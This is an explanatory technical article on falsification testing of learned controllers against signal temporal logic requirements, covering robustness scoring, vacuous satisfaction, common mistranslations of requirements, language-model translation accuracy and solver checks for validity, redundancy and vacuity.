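# Specification adequacy and vacuous satisfaction in the falsification of learned controllers

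## Testing a learned controller against a temporal logic requirement

Falsification tests control systems in simulation. Engineers state what the system must do as a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. A program searches for inputs that make the simulated system violate the formula. A violating run is a counterexample, which the engineers can replay to look for the fault. If the search finds no counterexample, the result is weaker, and its value depends on the formula and on what happened in the runs.

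Engineers developed this method of testing for conventional control software in cars, aircraft and medical devices, and now also apply it to learned controllers. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers can rarely predict from its weights what it will do in a given situation, so they test it in that situation. A proof would give stronger assurance, but *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh et al., 2018) describes complete formal verification as impossible for systems that interact with the physical world, and simulation as the common practice.

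### The control loop and the search around it

Models of control systems are usually closed loops, which Deshmukh, Jin and colleagues, in *Stochastic Local Search for Falsification of Hybrid Systems*, divide into a plant, a controller and outside inputs. The plant is the physical system being controlled. The controller reads measurements from the plant and sends it commands, and the plant's response changes the next measurements. The outside inputs come from users and surroundings. For a learned braking controller, the plant is the car with its brakes and tyres, the controller is a network that turns measured distance and speed into a brake signal between 0 and 1, and the outside inputs come from the vehicle ahead.

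A falsification tool runs a second loop around the control loop. An input generator produces the external inputs for one run, such as the speed of the vehicle ahead over half a minute. A simulator runs the plant and controller on those inputs and records a trace of every input and output signal. A monitor compares the trace with the formula and returns a number, the robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. An optimizer then uses the inputs tried so far and their robustness to choose the next inputs, aiming to lower the robustness. The loop stops at the first negative value or when the simulation budget runs out. This series of simulations is called a falsification campaign, and a campaign that ends without a violation is called a clean campaign.

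*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes an input generator for a standard benchmark, a model of a car with automatic transmission. The generator sets seven throttle values and three brake values, spaced evenly over 50 s, and interpolates between them, so the optimizer searches over ten numbers. The number of control points is a judgement call. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that with too few, a tool may be unable to produce the input shapes that cause failures, and with too many, the larger search space makes the optimizer less efficient. In the braking case, a generator that needs ten seconds or so to change the speed of the vehicle ahead will never produce an emergency stop.

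Some tools use simulated annealing or Bayesian optimization. FReaK fits a simpler model to the simulations so far, computes the least robust run in that model, and tries its inputs on the original system. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model that could read the formula and the names of the signals, and their method came first or tied for first on 14 of 21 benchmark formulas. The choice of optimizer can decide whether a tool finds a violation. In the yearly ARCH competition, each tool gets ten attempts per formula, with at most 1,500 simulations in each (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*). One benchmark is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory of earlier inputs. When tools could choose the shape of the input signal, FReaK found a violation of this benchmark's formula in all ten attempts, after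 45 simulations on average, while the other tools tried on it found none.

### Always, eventually and implication

Most of this work uses signal temporal logic (STL). An STL formula starts from comparisons between a signal and a constant, such as "speed < 120", and joins them with "not", "and", "or" and operators about time. Two of those operators carry most practical requirements:

- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "always", holds if $\varphi$ is true at every moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now.
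- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, "eventually", holds if $\varphi$ is true at one or more moments between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now.

"From now" matters when one operator is nested inside another, because the inner window is measured from each moment in the outer one. Both operators are special cases of the more general "until" operator.

Implication, $A \rightarrow B$, is shorthand for "not $A$, or $B$". It is therefore true whenever $A$ is false, whatever $B$ may be. Many requirements on controllers combine it with the two time operators in a request-response formula:

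$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\big(A \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,d]}\,B\big)$$

In words, whenever $A$ happens during the first $T$ seconds, $B$ must follow within $d$ seconds. $A$ is the antecedent and $B$ the consequent. *Formal Requirement Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) points out that the consequent needs its own time operator, because without one the system would have no time to respond.

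The ARCH benchmarks contain a formula of this kind for a neural network that holds a magnet in the air at a reference position. The formula requires that whenever the magnet is off by more than a tolerance, a full second inside the tolerance begins within 2 s. The tolerance is $0.005 + 0.03\,|\mathrm{Ref}|$, where Ref is the reference position, so it is 0.065 at a reference of 2.

A monitor needs a rule for time windows that extend past the end of a simulated trace. Bartocci and colleagues treat "eventually" as satisfied only if the event occurs before the trace ends, and "always" as satisfied if nothing has gone wrong by then. This rule can produce false alarms. If the antecedent occurs 0.5 s before the trace ends and the controller has 1 s to respond, a correct response after 0.8 s counts as a violation. Simulating a little longer than the outer window prevents this.

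### Robustness

A plain true-or-false verdict gives an optimizer nothing to work with until it happens on a violation. Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced the verdict with a margin for an older timed logic, and Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, did so for STL. A monitor computes the margin from the inside of the formula outwards:

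| Formula | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| $x > c$ | $x(t) - c$ |
| $x < c$ | $c - x(t)$ |
| not $\varphi$ | the robustness of $\varphi$ with its sign reversed |
| $\varphi$ and $\psi$ | the smaller of the two values |
| $\varphi$ or $\psi$ | the larger of the two values |
| always $\varphi$ in $[a,b]$ | the smallest value of $\varphi$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$ |
| eventually $\varphi$ in $[a,b]$ | the largest value of $\varphi$ between $t+a$ and $t+b$ |

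Since $A \rightarrow B$ means $\neg A \lor B$, its robustness is the larger of the robustness of $B$ and the sign-reversed robustness of $A$. The score of a whole trace is its robustness at time zero. Libraries such as RTAMT (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) do this arithmetic automatically. RTAMT also offers a variant that treats input and output signals differently.

One formula in the transmission benchmark is "always in [0,20] s, speed below 120", and its robustness is 120 minus the top speed in that window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues show two runs that differ only in how long the driver keeps the throttle open. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 and the robustness is −0.21, so the run is a counterexample. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the speed peaks at 119.6 within the window and the robustness is about +0.42, so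 the run satisfies the formula even though the car exceeds 120 shortly after the window ends.

Bartocci and colleagues state two properties of the robustness score. A nonzero score is positive if the trace satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it. And if a trace satisfies the formula with score $r$, then so does every trace whose signals stay within a distance of less than $r$ from it at every moment, though possibly with a different score. Robustness thus measures how much the signals can be disturbed without changing the verdict. It does not measure whether the controller did anything to bring that verdict about.

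### A braking controller scored by hand

Take the learned braking controller again, with this requirement: always in [0,30] s, if the gap to the vehicle ahead is below 20 m, the brake signal exceeds 0.5 within 1 s. As a formula:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\big(\text{gap} < 20 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,1]}\,(\text{brake} > 0.5)\big)$$

By the rules above, the part inside "always" has this value at time $t$:

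$$v(t) = \max\Big(\text{gap}(t) - 20,\;\; \max_{t' \in [t,\,t+1]} \text{brake}(t') - 0.5\Big)$$

The score of the trace is the smallest $v(t)$ over the 30 s, so high values at other moments cannot offset a single low one. The table gives $v(t)$ at a few possible moments.

| Moment | Gap term | Brake term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap 26 m, no braking | 6 | −0.5 | 6 |
| Gap 15 m, brake reaches 0.8 in time | −5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
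| Gap 15 m, brake reaches only 0.2 | −5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gap 20.3 m, no braking | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Gap 0 m (collision), no braking | −20 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Suppose that in one run the smallest gap is 26 m and the controller never brakes. The smallest value of $v$ is 6, so the run scores 6. A run in which the gap falls to 15 m and the controller brakes properly scores at most 0.3. The first run scores far better even though it never tested the controller.

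Once the gap is below 20 m, the gap term is negative, so a positive value can come only from the brake term, which cannot exceed 0.5 because the brake signal stops at 1. Every run that triggers the rule therefore scores between −0.5 and 0.5. A run that never triggers it can score much higher. If its smallest gap is 60 m, for example, it scores 40.

Part of the imbalance comes from units, since the gap runs to tens of metres and the brake signal only from 0 to 1. Falsification researchers call this the scale problem, where one signal masks another when the monitor compares their margins. Khandait and colleagues describe a tool, ForeSee, that works around it by scoring some parts of a formula as true or false. Rescaling by itself changes only the ranking. If the engineers measure the gap in hundreds of metres, the run without braking scores 0.06 and drops below the run with good braking, but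 it still passes even though the controller has done nothing.

The fourth row shows why the score alone is not always enough to determine whether a run tested the controller. A car that gets no closer than 20.3 m to the vehicle ahead and never brakes scores 0.3, the same as a car that brakes to 0.8 at 15 m. In this example, a score above 0.5 proves that the rule never applied during the run. A positive score below 0.5 is ambiguous, so someone has to look at the trace.

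The optimizer offers some protection against vacuous satisfaction. It searches for runs with lower scores, and violating an implication requires a true antecedent and a false consequent. From a run that scores 6, the score can fall only if the gap shrinks, so the search tends towards runs that trigger the rule. This tendency depends on how the engineers wrote the antecedent. If they use a true-or-false signal such as "obstacle detected" instead of a distance, its robustness is usually defined as plus or minus infinity. Every run without a detection then scores infinity, so a near approach that goes undetected gets the same score as an empty road.

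Signals with only a few possible values cause a milder form of the same problem. Four of the transmission formulas concern the selected gear, and their robustness stays flat at values such as 0.5 across many different inputs. The language model used by Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found violations of two of these formulas in every attempt. For the other two, it found none in any of its ten attempts, each allowed up to 100 simulations, although FReaK had needed fewer than ten simulations on average for either.

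### What a clean campaign asserts

Suppose the braking controller is tested in 1,500 simulations and every score is positive. The engineers then know that none of those 1,500 traces violates the formula. They don't know whether inputs the generator didn't produce would lead to a violation, or whether the controller would violate another formula, even a closely related one. In the magnet benchmark, raising the factor in the tolerance from 0.03 to 0.04 widens the tolerance at a reference position of 2 from 0.065 to 0.085. With that change, the average number of simulations FReaK needed to find a violation on the same controller rose from 2.0 to 30.9.

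Incomplete search and simulator error are further, separate reasons for doubt. Peltomäki and Porres (2025) acknowledge in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* that falsification can miss faults, and the simulated car may not move as the real one does. But even a flawless search on an exact simulator would leave two questions open, one about the formula and one about the traces.

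The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that people write these formulas by hand, and what they write can fall short of what they want. The braking rule is meant to prevent collisions, but it mentions only a gap and a brake signal. A controller could tap the brake to 0.8 for a tenth of a second, twice a second, while the car rolls into the vehicle ahead. Every one-second window would contain a tap, so the brake term would always be 0.3, and the run that ends in a crash would score the same 0.3 as the run with good braking. Specification adequacy is the degree to which satisfying the formulas amounts to behaving as intended, and here it is low. Dokhanchi and colleagues warn that passing an incorrect requirement gives a system's developers a false sense of correctness.

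A test campaign that finds no violations may not have exercised the formula. If the vehicle ahead stayed at least 26 m away in all 1,500 runs, any controller would have passed, including one whose brake signal is always zero. Logicians call a formula vacuously satisfied when some part of it played no role in making it true, typically because the antecedent never occurred. Dokhanchi and colleagues do not consider such a trace a useful test.

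The two faults need different repairs. Harsher traffic will bring the gap below 20 m and test the idle controller, but it will not expose the controller that taps, because that controller satisfies the formula on every trace. Adding a minimum gap to the requirement catches the tapping, but runs where nothing comes close still satisfy the stricter formula as easily as they did the old one.

A mistake in the formula can look like a weakness in the test inputs. If an engineer types 2 m instead of 20 m for the distance that triggers a rule, a car that brakes sensibly may never get close enough to trigger it, and the campaign looks like one in which the traffic was too gentle. An antecedent that never occurs is therefore a reason to check the formula as well as the inputs.

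## How a requirement is mistranslated or left out

A formula can differ from what people meant through an error as simple as a mistyped distance. Engineers also choose the wrong logical connective, start a time window at the wrong moment, measure a signal that only roughly tracks what they care about, or assume too much about the system's surroundings. They leave some requirements out of the specification entirely.

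Testing is more likely to expose a mistake that makes a formula too strict than one that makes it too weak. An overly strict formula produces counterexamples, and an engineer who replays them has a good chance of noticing that the controller did nothing wrong. If the formula is too weak, nobody has a reason to reread it. The mistakes that remain when a campaign finds no counterexamples are therefore mostly ones that weakened the formula.

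### An "if" in place of an "and"

Dokhanchi and colleagues ran an online survey in which people with a working knowledge of temporal logic turned English requirements into formulas. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 s the speed goes over 100 and stays there for 20 s. A respondent with a background in formal logic answered:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\big(v > 100 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,(v > 100)\big)$$

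This formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true of every possible trace. We can show this by considering separately the traces whose speed is at or below 100 at some point in the first 30 s and those whose speed stays above 100 throughout.

- Suppose it is, at some moment $t$. Then the antecedent is false at $t$, so the implication is true there, and that is enough for "eventually".
- Suppose it never is. Then the speed exceeds 100 from 0 to 30 s, which includes the 20 s after time zero. The consequent is true at time zero, and so are the implication and the whole formula.

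A parked car satisfies the formula through the first case. The respondent needed "and":

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}\big(v > 100 \;\land\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}\,(v > 100)\big)$$

With "and", a parked car has a robustness of −100, and a car that reaches 130 within 30 s and stays there has a robustness of 30. With the implication, any car that starts from rest scores 100 at time zero, and "eventually" takes the largest value over time. Every such run therefore scores exactly 100 unless the car holds more than 200 for 20 s, so the optimizer has no differences in score to guide its search.

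It is easy to misuse implication under "eventually" because it is the right connective under "always", where moments when the antecedent is false are supposed to pass. Under "eventually", one such moment satisfies the whole formula. A user of ViSpec, a tool for drawing requirements as diagrams, produced the same formula for nearly the same sentence, so the mistake does not come only from writing formulas by hand.

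Dokhanchi and colleagues' own test formulas include one with this pattern. The English version of their fourth requirement for the automatic transmission is that within 10 s the speed is below 80, and from that point on the engine speed is always below 4500 rpm. Their formula, with $\omega$ for engine speed, is:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\big(v \le 80 \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(\omega \le 4500)\big)$$

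If the car exceeds 80 at any moment in the first 10 s, the antecedent is false at that moment and the formula is satisfied whatever the engine does. Unlike the survey answer, this formula can fail, but in a 30 s simulation it does so only if the car stays at or below 80 for the first 10 s and the engine exceeds 4500 rpm at 10 s or later. The formula therefore does not check the engine when the car accelerates hard, which is when one would most want to check it.

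*Benchmarks for Temporal Logic Requirements for Automotive Systems* (Hoxha, Abbas and Fainekos, 2015) states the original requirement with an "and", and requires the speed to be above the threshold, not below it. The later version changed both the connective and the direction of the comparison, so a parked car with its engine idling, which fails the original, now passes. Hoxha and Fainekos co-wrote both papers.

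### Windows, thresholds and stand-in signals

Another requirement in the same benchmark forbids a change from second gear to first and back to second in under 2.5 s. Hoxha and colleagues wrote that whenever the car is in second gear and will be in first at the next step, it must stay out of second throughout the window $(0, 2.5]$, which excludes the present moment. Dokhanchi and colleagues printed the window as $[0, 2.5]$, which includes the present moment. Their version therefore requires the car to be out of second gear at the same instant that it is in second gear and triggers the rule. This is impossible, so a run can satisfy the formula only by never triggering it, which means never shifting from second gear to first. This may be a misprint, but a monitor would apply the formula as written.

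Nesting goes wrong in a similar way. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, describe a system that questions the user about unclear requirements before translating them. In their worked example, if signal $x_1$ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 s, signal $x_2$ must "decrease 0.5" for the next 30 s. The system asks when those 30 s begin, and the user replies that they begin when $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is:

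$$\mathbf{F}_{[10,150]}\,(x_1 > 0.2) \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(x_2 < 0.5)$$

The second window is not nested inside another time operator, so it is measured from the start of the trace. If $x_1$ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 s, the formula constrains $x_2$ from 0 to 30 s instead of from 100 to 130 s. The formula therefore does not reflect the user's answer. The translation also replaced a decrease with "below 0.5", which constrains the signal's level rather than its change.

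Thresholds are often mistranslated because their units are not converted. *ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an altitude of 10,000 ft and a speed of 200 knots have to be converted to 3048 m and 102.89 m/s because the signals are metric. Leaving the 10,000 unchanged would require an altitude more than three times as high. Verbs can also be mistranslated, since "goes over 100" can mean either crossing 100 or being above it. A car that starts a run at 110 and stays above 100 meets the requirement only under the second reading.

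Sometimes the threshold is right but the signal is only a proxy for what the requirement is about. Hoxha and colleagues include a fuel controller whose purpose is to burn fuel and oxygen completely, but the formula constrains the air-to-fuel ratio. Whenever the ratio leaves its bounds, it must return within 1 s to begin a full second inside them. A ratio that alternates throughout the run between just under a second outside and just over a second inside satisfies the formula, even though it is out of bounds almost half the time. The formula also puts no limit on how far out of bounds the ratio may go.

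### Assumptions and omissions

No controller copes with everything, so engineers put conditions on the surroundings into the antecedent. Suppose the learned braking controller has to keep a gap of 2 m, provided that the vehicle ahead never slows by more than 4 m/s²:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(\text{slowing} \le 4) \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}\,(\text{gap} > 2)$$

Drivers brake harder than that in an emergency. The condition also covers the whole run, so one sharp stop at 28 s means a collision at 5 s doesn't count as a violation.

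The input generator can carry an assumption that appears in no formula. In the transmission benchmark, the car always starts from rest, and the tester sets the range of the brake input to model a particular engine load, such as driving uphill. A tester who picks a narrow range has assumed gentle roads. Leaving out a needed assumption, by contrast, can produce false violations. The fuel controller shuts the system down when more than one sensor fails, but one of its formulas forbids zero fuel flow for more than a second. If the shutdown cuts the fuel, the monitor reports the designed response as a violation.

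A missing requirement is the hardest of these faults to find, because there is no text to reread. The braking formula in the previous section comes with no requirement that the car go anywhere, so a controller that holds the brake fully on from the start satisfies the formula. Algorithms that look for logical defects would catch the survey tautology but not this omission, and gaps of this kind have contributed to real accidents.

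### How often people get it wrong

The best data on how people write formulas are for linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL in which time is a sequence of steps and the operators don't specify durations. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and later 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. The test statements were short and mostly about three coloured lights or the parts of a locomotive.

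| Task | Students, wrong | Researchers, wrong | Students thinking aloud, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to LTL | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| LTL to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

All three groups did worse at writing formulas than at reading them. The researchers' 28% is based on only 58 answers, and the students could check their syntax but were not supposed to use a tool that checks meaning, which real engineers might have. The most common writing error was leaving out an "always". For example, people wrote $\mathbf{G}(x \rightarrow y)$ where the answer was $\mathbf{G}(x \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,y)$. This error weakens the formula, which then requires $y$ only at the moments when $x$ holds, and not from then on.

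A reviewer has to think of everything a formula permits, not just paraphrase it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested that skill on 62 adults recruited from a pool of public volunteers and from formal methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 set-ups of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with an STL specification for the blue team's movements. For each set-up, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

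The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the 60 specifications in the pool were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned toward that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, where a requirement was missing or too weak. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

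Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Putting the formula into indented English or a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although people said they preferred the English. An engineer who has worked on one braking system for years may do better than these participants, who were all new to the game, but the specifications were also short by industrial standards. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

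### Translation by language models

Writing formulas is slow and error-prone, so several groups have trained or prompted language models to do it. Their reported accuracy varies widely, partly because some groups check whether the output matches a reference formula as text, while others check whether the two formulas have the same meaning.

Ye and colleagues used both kinds of measure. Their strict score compares the structure of the two formulas. It ignores the order of terms joined by "and" or "or" and tolerates small numerical differences, but it marks an equivalent formula of another shape as wrong. They then had people judge 100 randomly chosen English cases by meaning. The results for three models, one of them a small model that they had trained for the task, were:

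| Model | Strict match | Same meaning, by human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

Strict matching had marked half of Claude's correct answers as wrong, and the small model's large lead disappeared once people judged the answers by meaning. Even so, each model got about half the requirements wrong. The general models invented operators, mishandled unit conversions and mixed up signals, while the small model's errors mainly involved ambiguous events such as "rises above". The models date from the first half of 2026, and later ones may do better.

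Fang and colleagues compared each translated formula with the reference, position by position, and counted the matching symbols. The survey tautology scores almost perfectly on this measure because it differs from the correct formula in only one symbol. They also generated sample traces, some satisfying the reference and some violating it, and counted how often the two formulas classified a trace the same way. On DeepSTL, a benchmark of machine-generated sentences, their system scored 67% on symbols and 83% on traces, while Claude 4 Sonnet, prompted directly, scored 40% and 58%. Agreement on traces does measure meaning, but it is a lenient test, because a tautology scores 50% if half the sample traces satisfy the reference.

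Other work relied more on text. *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) used three text scores and human annotators, who checked operators, values, syntax and meaning. During training, *RESTL* (2025) rewarded a model partly for producing a formula close to the reference in length and wording.

Models also produce formulas that have the right structure but refer to the wrong signals. The clearest measurements are again for LTL. *GinSign* (2025) reports that 95 to 99% of formulas from one translator, NL2TL, were logically equivalent to the reference when the evaluation ignored what the propositions referred to. The figure fell to 46 to 60% when each proposition also had to refer to the right part of the system. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, found the same weakness in several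 translators that had scored almost perfectly on older benchmarks. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), when given no examples, the older model GPT-4o produced valid syntax 67% of the time but a formula with the right meaning only 8% of the time.

Some errors come from ambiguity in the English requirement. Words like "soon" leave out a number, and "within the next 30 seconds" may leave unclear when the 30 seconds begin. When Fang and colleagues asked five general language models whether a requirement was ambiguous, the models were right 43 to 55% of the time, which is about chance. Three computer science students with basic training in STL were right 72% of the time, and a detector trained for the task was right 93% of the time.

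One way to check a translation is to turn the formula back into English and compare it with the original requirement. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses one prompt for the back-translation and another that asks a model to rate how well the two sentences agree. The back-translation uses placeholders such as "prop_1" instead of real signals and thresholds, so this check would miss a formula that monitors the wrong signal. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) leaves the judgement to people, and gives them a short explanation of each formula and a timeline drawing so that they need no training in logic. Siu and colleagues' participants did no better with English text than with symbols, which is a reason for caution about this approach.

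## Checking formulas for logical defects before simulation

Engineers can find some mistakes in a formula before they simulate anything. The survey tautology is a mistake whatever the system, and a program can prove this from the formula alone. Dokhanchi and colleagues built a program that first checks whether the formula is always true or never true, then whether one part of it follows from the rest, and finally whether any part has no effect on its meaning. A formula that fails one check goes back to its author before the next check runs.

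These checks all reduce to satisfiability, which is whether any trace makes a formula true. A solver is a program that either finds such a trace or proves that none exists. It can also check whether $\varphi$ entails $\psi$, meaning that every trace that satisfies $\varphi$ also satisfies $\psi$, because this holds exactly when no trace satisfies $\varphi \land \neg\psi$.

In the table below, $\Phi$ is a specification made of several formulas joined by "and", $\varphi_i$ is one of these conjuncts, and $\Phi \setminus \varphi_i$ is the specification without it. A literal $l$ is a comparison or its negation, and $\varphi_i[l \leftarrow \bot]$ is $\varphi_i$ with one occurrence of $l$ replaced by "false".

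| Check | Defect | The solver proves that no trace satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | $\Phi$ is never true | $\Phi$ |
| Validity | $\Phi$ is always true | $\neg\Phi$ |
| Redundancy | $\Phi \setminus \varphi_i$ entails $\varphi_i$ | $(\Phi \setminus \varphi_i) \land \neg\varphi_i$ |
| Inherent vacuity | $\Phi$ entails $\varphi_i[l \leftarrow \bot]$ | $\Phi \land \neg(\varphi_i[l \leftarrow \bot])$ |

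### Validity, redundancy and inherent vacuity

To pass the validity check, a formula must be true of some traces and false of others. The name is confusing because logicians call a formula valid if it is always true, and such a formula fails this check. A falsification campaign would soon expose a formula that is never true, since the first simulation would violate it, but it would never expose a tautology, because no simulation can violate one.

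A conjunct is redundant if removing it would change nothing. One ViSpec user, given nearly the same requirement as the survey respondent, wrote:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(v > 100) \;\land\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(v > 100)$$

A car that exceeds 100 within 20 s also does so within 30 s, so the first conjunct is redundant. Deleting it would not fix the real mistake, which is that the formula omits the requirement that the speed stay above 100 for 20 s.

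Deleting it can even make things worse. Another requirement was that at every point in the first 40 s, the speed will go over 100 in the next 10 s. Someone wrote:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}(v > 100) \;\land\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,40]}\,\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(v > 100)$$

The program reports the second conjunct as redundant, yet that conjunct is the correct formula. Without it, the specification requires a speed above 100 for the whole 40 s, which every car that starts from rest violates. A reported redundancy is a reason to recheck the English requirement, but the engineer still has to work out what went wrong.

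Dokhanchi and colleagues call every redundant specification "wrong", but Henkel, Hauff and colleagues say in *Scalable Redundancy Detection for Real-Time Requirements* that redundancy is not in itself a defect and that some specifications cannot avoid it. That seems right for long documents, where people may repeat a requirement on purpose, but a redundant conjunct in a short formula by a single author is more likely to be a mistake.

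To check for vacuity, the program first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to single comparisons and every implication becomes an "or". It then replaces one literal at a time with "false". After this rewriting, the replacement can never make the formula easier to satisfy, so the altered formula always entails the original. If the original also entails the altered formula, the two are equivalent, so the literal has no effect and the formula is inherently vacuous, whatever system it describes.

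The gear formula with the misprinted window is an example. With $g_1$ and $g_2$ for first and second gear, it reads:

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,27.5]}\big((g_2 \land \mathbf{F}_{(0,0.04]}\,g_1) \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,2.5]}\,\neg g_2\big)$$

A run can satisfy this formula only by never shifting from second gear to first, so replacing the consequent with "false" would not change the formula's meaning. The vacuity check would therefore have exposed the misprint. Dokhanchi and colleagues, who present the check in the same paper, also print a companion formula about staying in first gear that has the same defect.

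### Thresholds on the same signal

The solver that Dokhanchi and colleagues used works on metric interval temporal logic (MITL), a timed logic whose signals are either true or false. A direct translation of an STL formula gives each comparison its own signal, such as $a$ for "speed above 100" and $b$ for "speed above 80". The solver treats these signals as unrelated, so it will consider traces in which $a$ is true and $b$ is false, which is impossible because any speed above 100 is also above 80.

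This can hide a defect. Take a simplified version of their example:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(v > 100) \;\lor\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(v > 80)$$

The first half is redundant, since any car that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80. To detect this, the solver has to prove that no trace satisfies the whole formula while violating the second half. With unrelated signals, it immediately finds such a trace, in which $a$ is true at some moment and $b$ never is, and the program passes the formula.

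The remedy is to divide the speeds into ranges that don't overlap. The program keeps $a$ for speeds above 100 and adds $c$ for speeds above 80 and up to 100. "Speed above 80" then becomes $a \lor c$, and the formula becomes:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,a \;\lor\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}(a \lor c)$$

Now every trace that satisfies the first half also satisfies the second, and the solver can prove that the first half has no effect. The program finds the overlaps by trying all combinations of the comparisons in the formula.

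Skipping this step leads to missed defects but not to false alarms. The program reports a defect only when the solver proves that no trace of a certain kind exists, and impossible traces can only prevent that proof.

### Checking what people wrote

Dokhanchi and colleagues applied the three checks to formulas from a user study of the diagram tool ViSpec. For that study, Hoxha, Mavridis and Fainekos (2015), in *VISPEC*, recruited 20 people from Arizona State University, mostly engineering students with little or no experience of requirements, and ten from local industry who had worked with requirements. After a 90-second tutorial, each participant had up to 45 minutes to express ten English requirements about a car's speed and engine speed as diagrams, which the tool turned into formulas.

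| Check | Formulas checked | Formulas that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 87 | 5 |
| Redundancy | 82 | 9 |
| Inherent vacuity | 73 | 5 |

The program rejected 19 of the 87 formulas (22%), and the other 68 passed all three checks. Thirty people with ten tasks each could have produced 300 formulas, and Dokhanchi and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 87, so the rejection rate may be different for everything the participants wrote. The redundancy check looked only at the outermost conjunctions, so it could not catch a redundant conjunct deeper inside a formula.

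One of the vacuous formulas was an answer to the hardest-looking task. The requirement was that if the speed goes over 80 in the first 40 s, and the engine then goes over 4000 rpm within 20 s, the speed must be over 100 for the next 30 s. The participant's formula, with $\omega$ for engine speed, was:

$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,40]}\Big(\big(v > 80 \rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(\omega > 4000)\big) \;\land\; \mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(v > 100)\Big)$$

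The second conjunct requires the speed to be above 100 at the moment that satisfies "eventually", so the condition "if the speed is above 80" has no effect and the formula requires high speed unconditionally. A parked car therefore violates the formula, even though it meets the English requirement because its speed never rises above 80.

### How long the proofs take

The program took 39,645 s (about eleven hours) to check that formula. Checking the survey tautology took 7 s, and the two redundant formulas quoted above took 14 s and 29 s. The average time rose with the number of literals and temporal operators.

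Satisfiability for MITL is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case any solver needs memory exponential in the formula's size. Requirements are usually short enough for this not to matter, but the formula that took eleven hours to check has only four literals. For each of two literals, the solver spent more than 19,500 s proving that no trace of the relevant kind exists. Stopping at the first defect would have halved the total time. Even eleven hours may be acceptable for a check that runs once, before a long campaign.

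A shortcut is to remove the time windows and give the formula to a solver for LTL, whose operators have no durations. This works in two cases, again after moving every "not" inwards:

- If "always" is the only temporal operator, removing the windows makes the formula stricter, because each condition now has to hold for good. If some trace satisfies the stricter formula, it satisfies the original too.
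- If "eventually" is the only temporal operator, removing the windows makes the formula more lenient. If no trace satisfies the lenient formula, none satisfies the original.

In eight tests, Dokhanchi and colleagues found the LTL solver 36 to 333 times faster, with the largest gain cutting the time from 15.4 s to 0.05 s. All eight formulas used only "always". For such formulas, the LTL solver can show that a satisfying trace exists but cannot prove that none does. It can therefore clear sound formulas quickly, but they found no case in which it confirmed a defect. It would not have helped with the eleven-hour formula, which mixes "always" and "eventually".

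More recent solvers avoid the translation to MITL. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (Melani, Bartocci and Chiari, 2025) describes a solver that works through an STL formula one time step at a time, branching wherever the formula allows a choice and dropping branches that contain a contradiction. It compares thresholds directly, so it doesn't need to split signals into ranges. It requires discrete time and bounded time windows. The worst case remains EXPSPACE-complete, but the solver saves work by skipping stretches of time in which nothing new happens.

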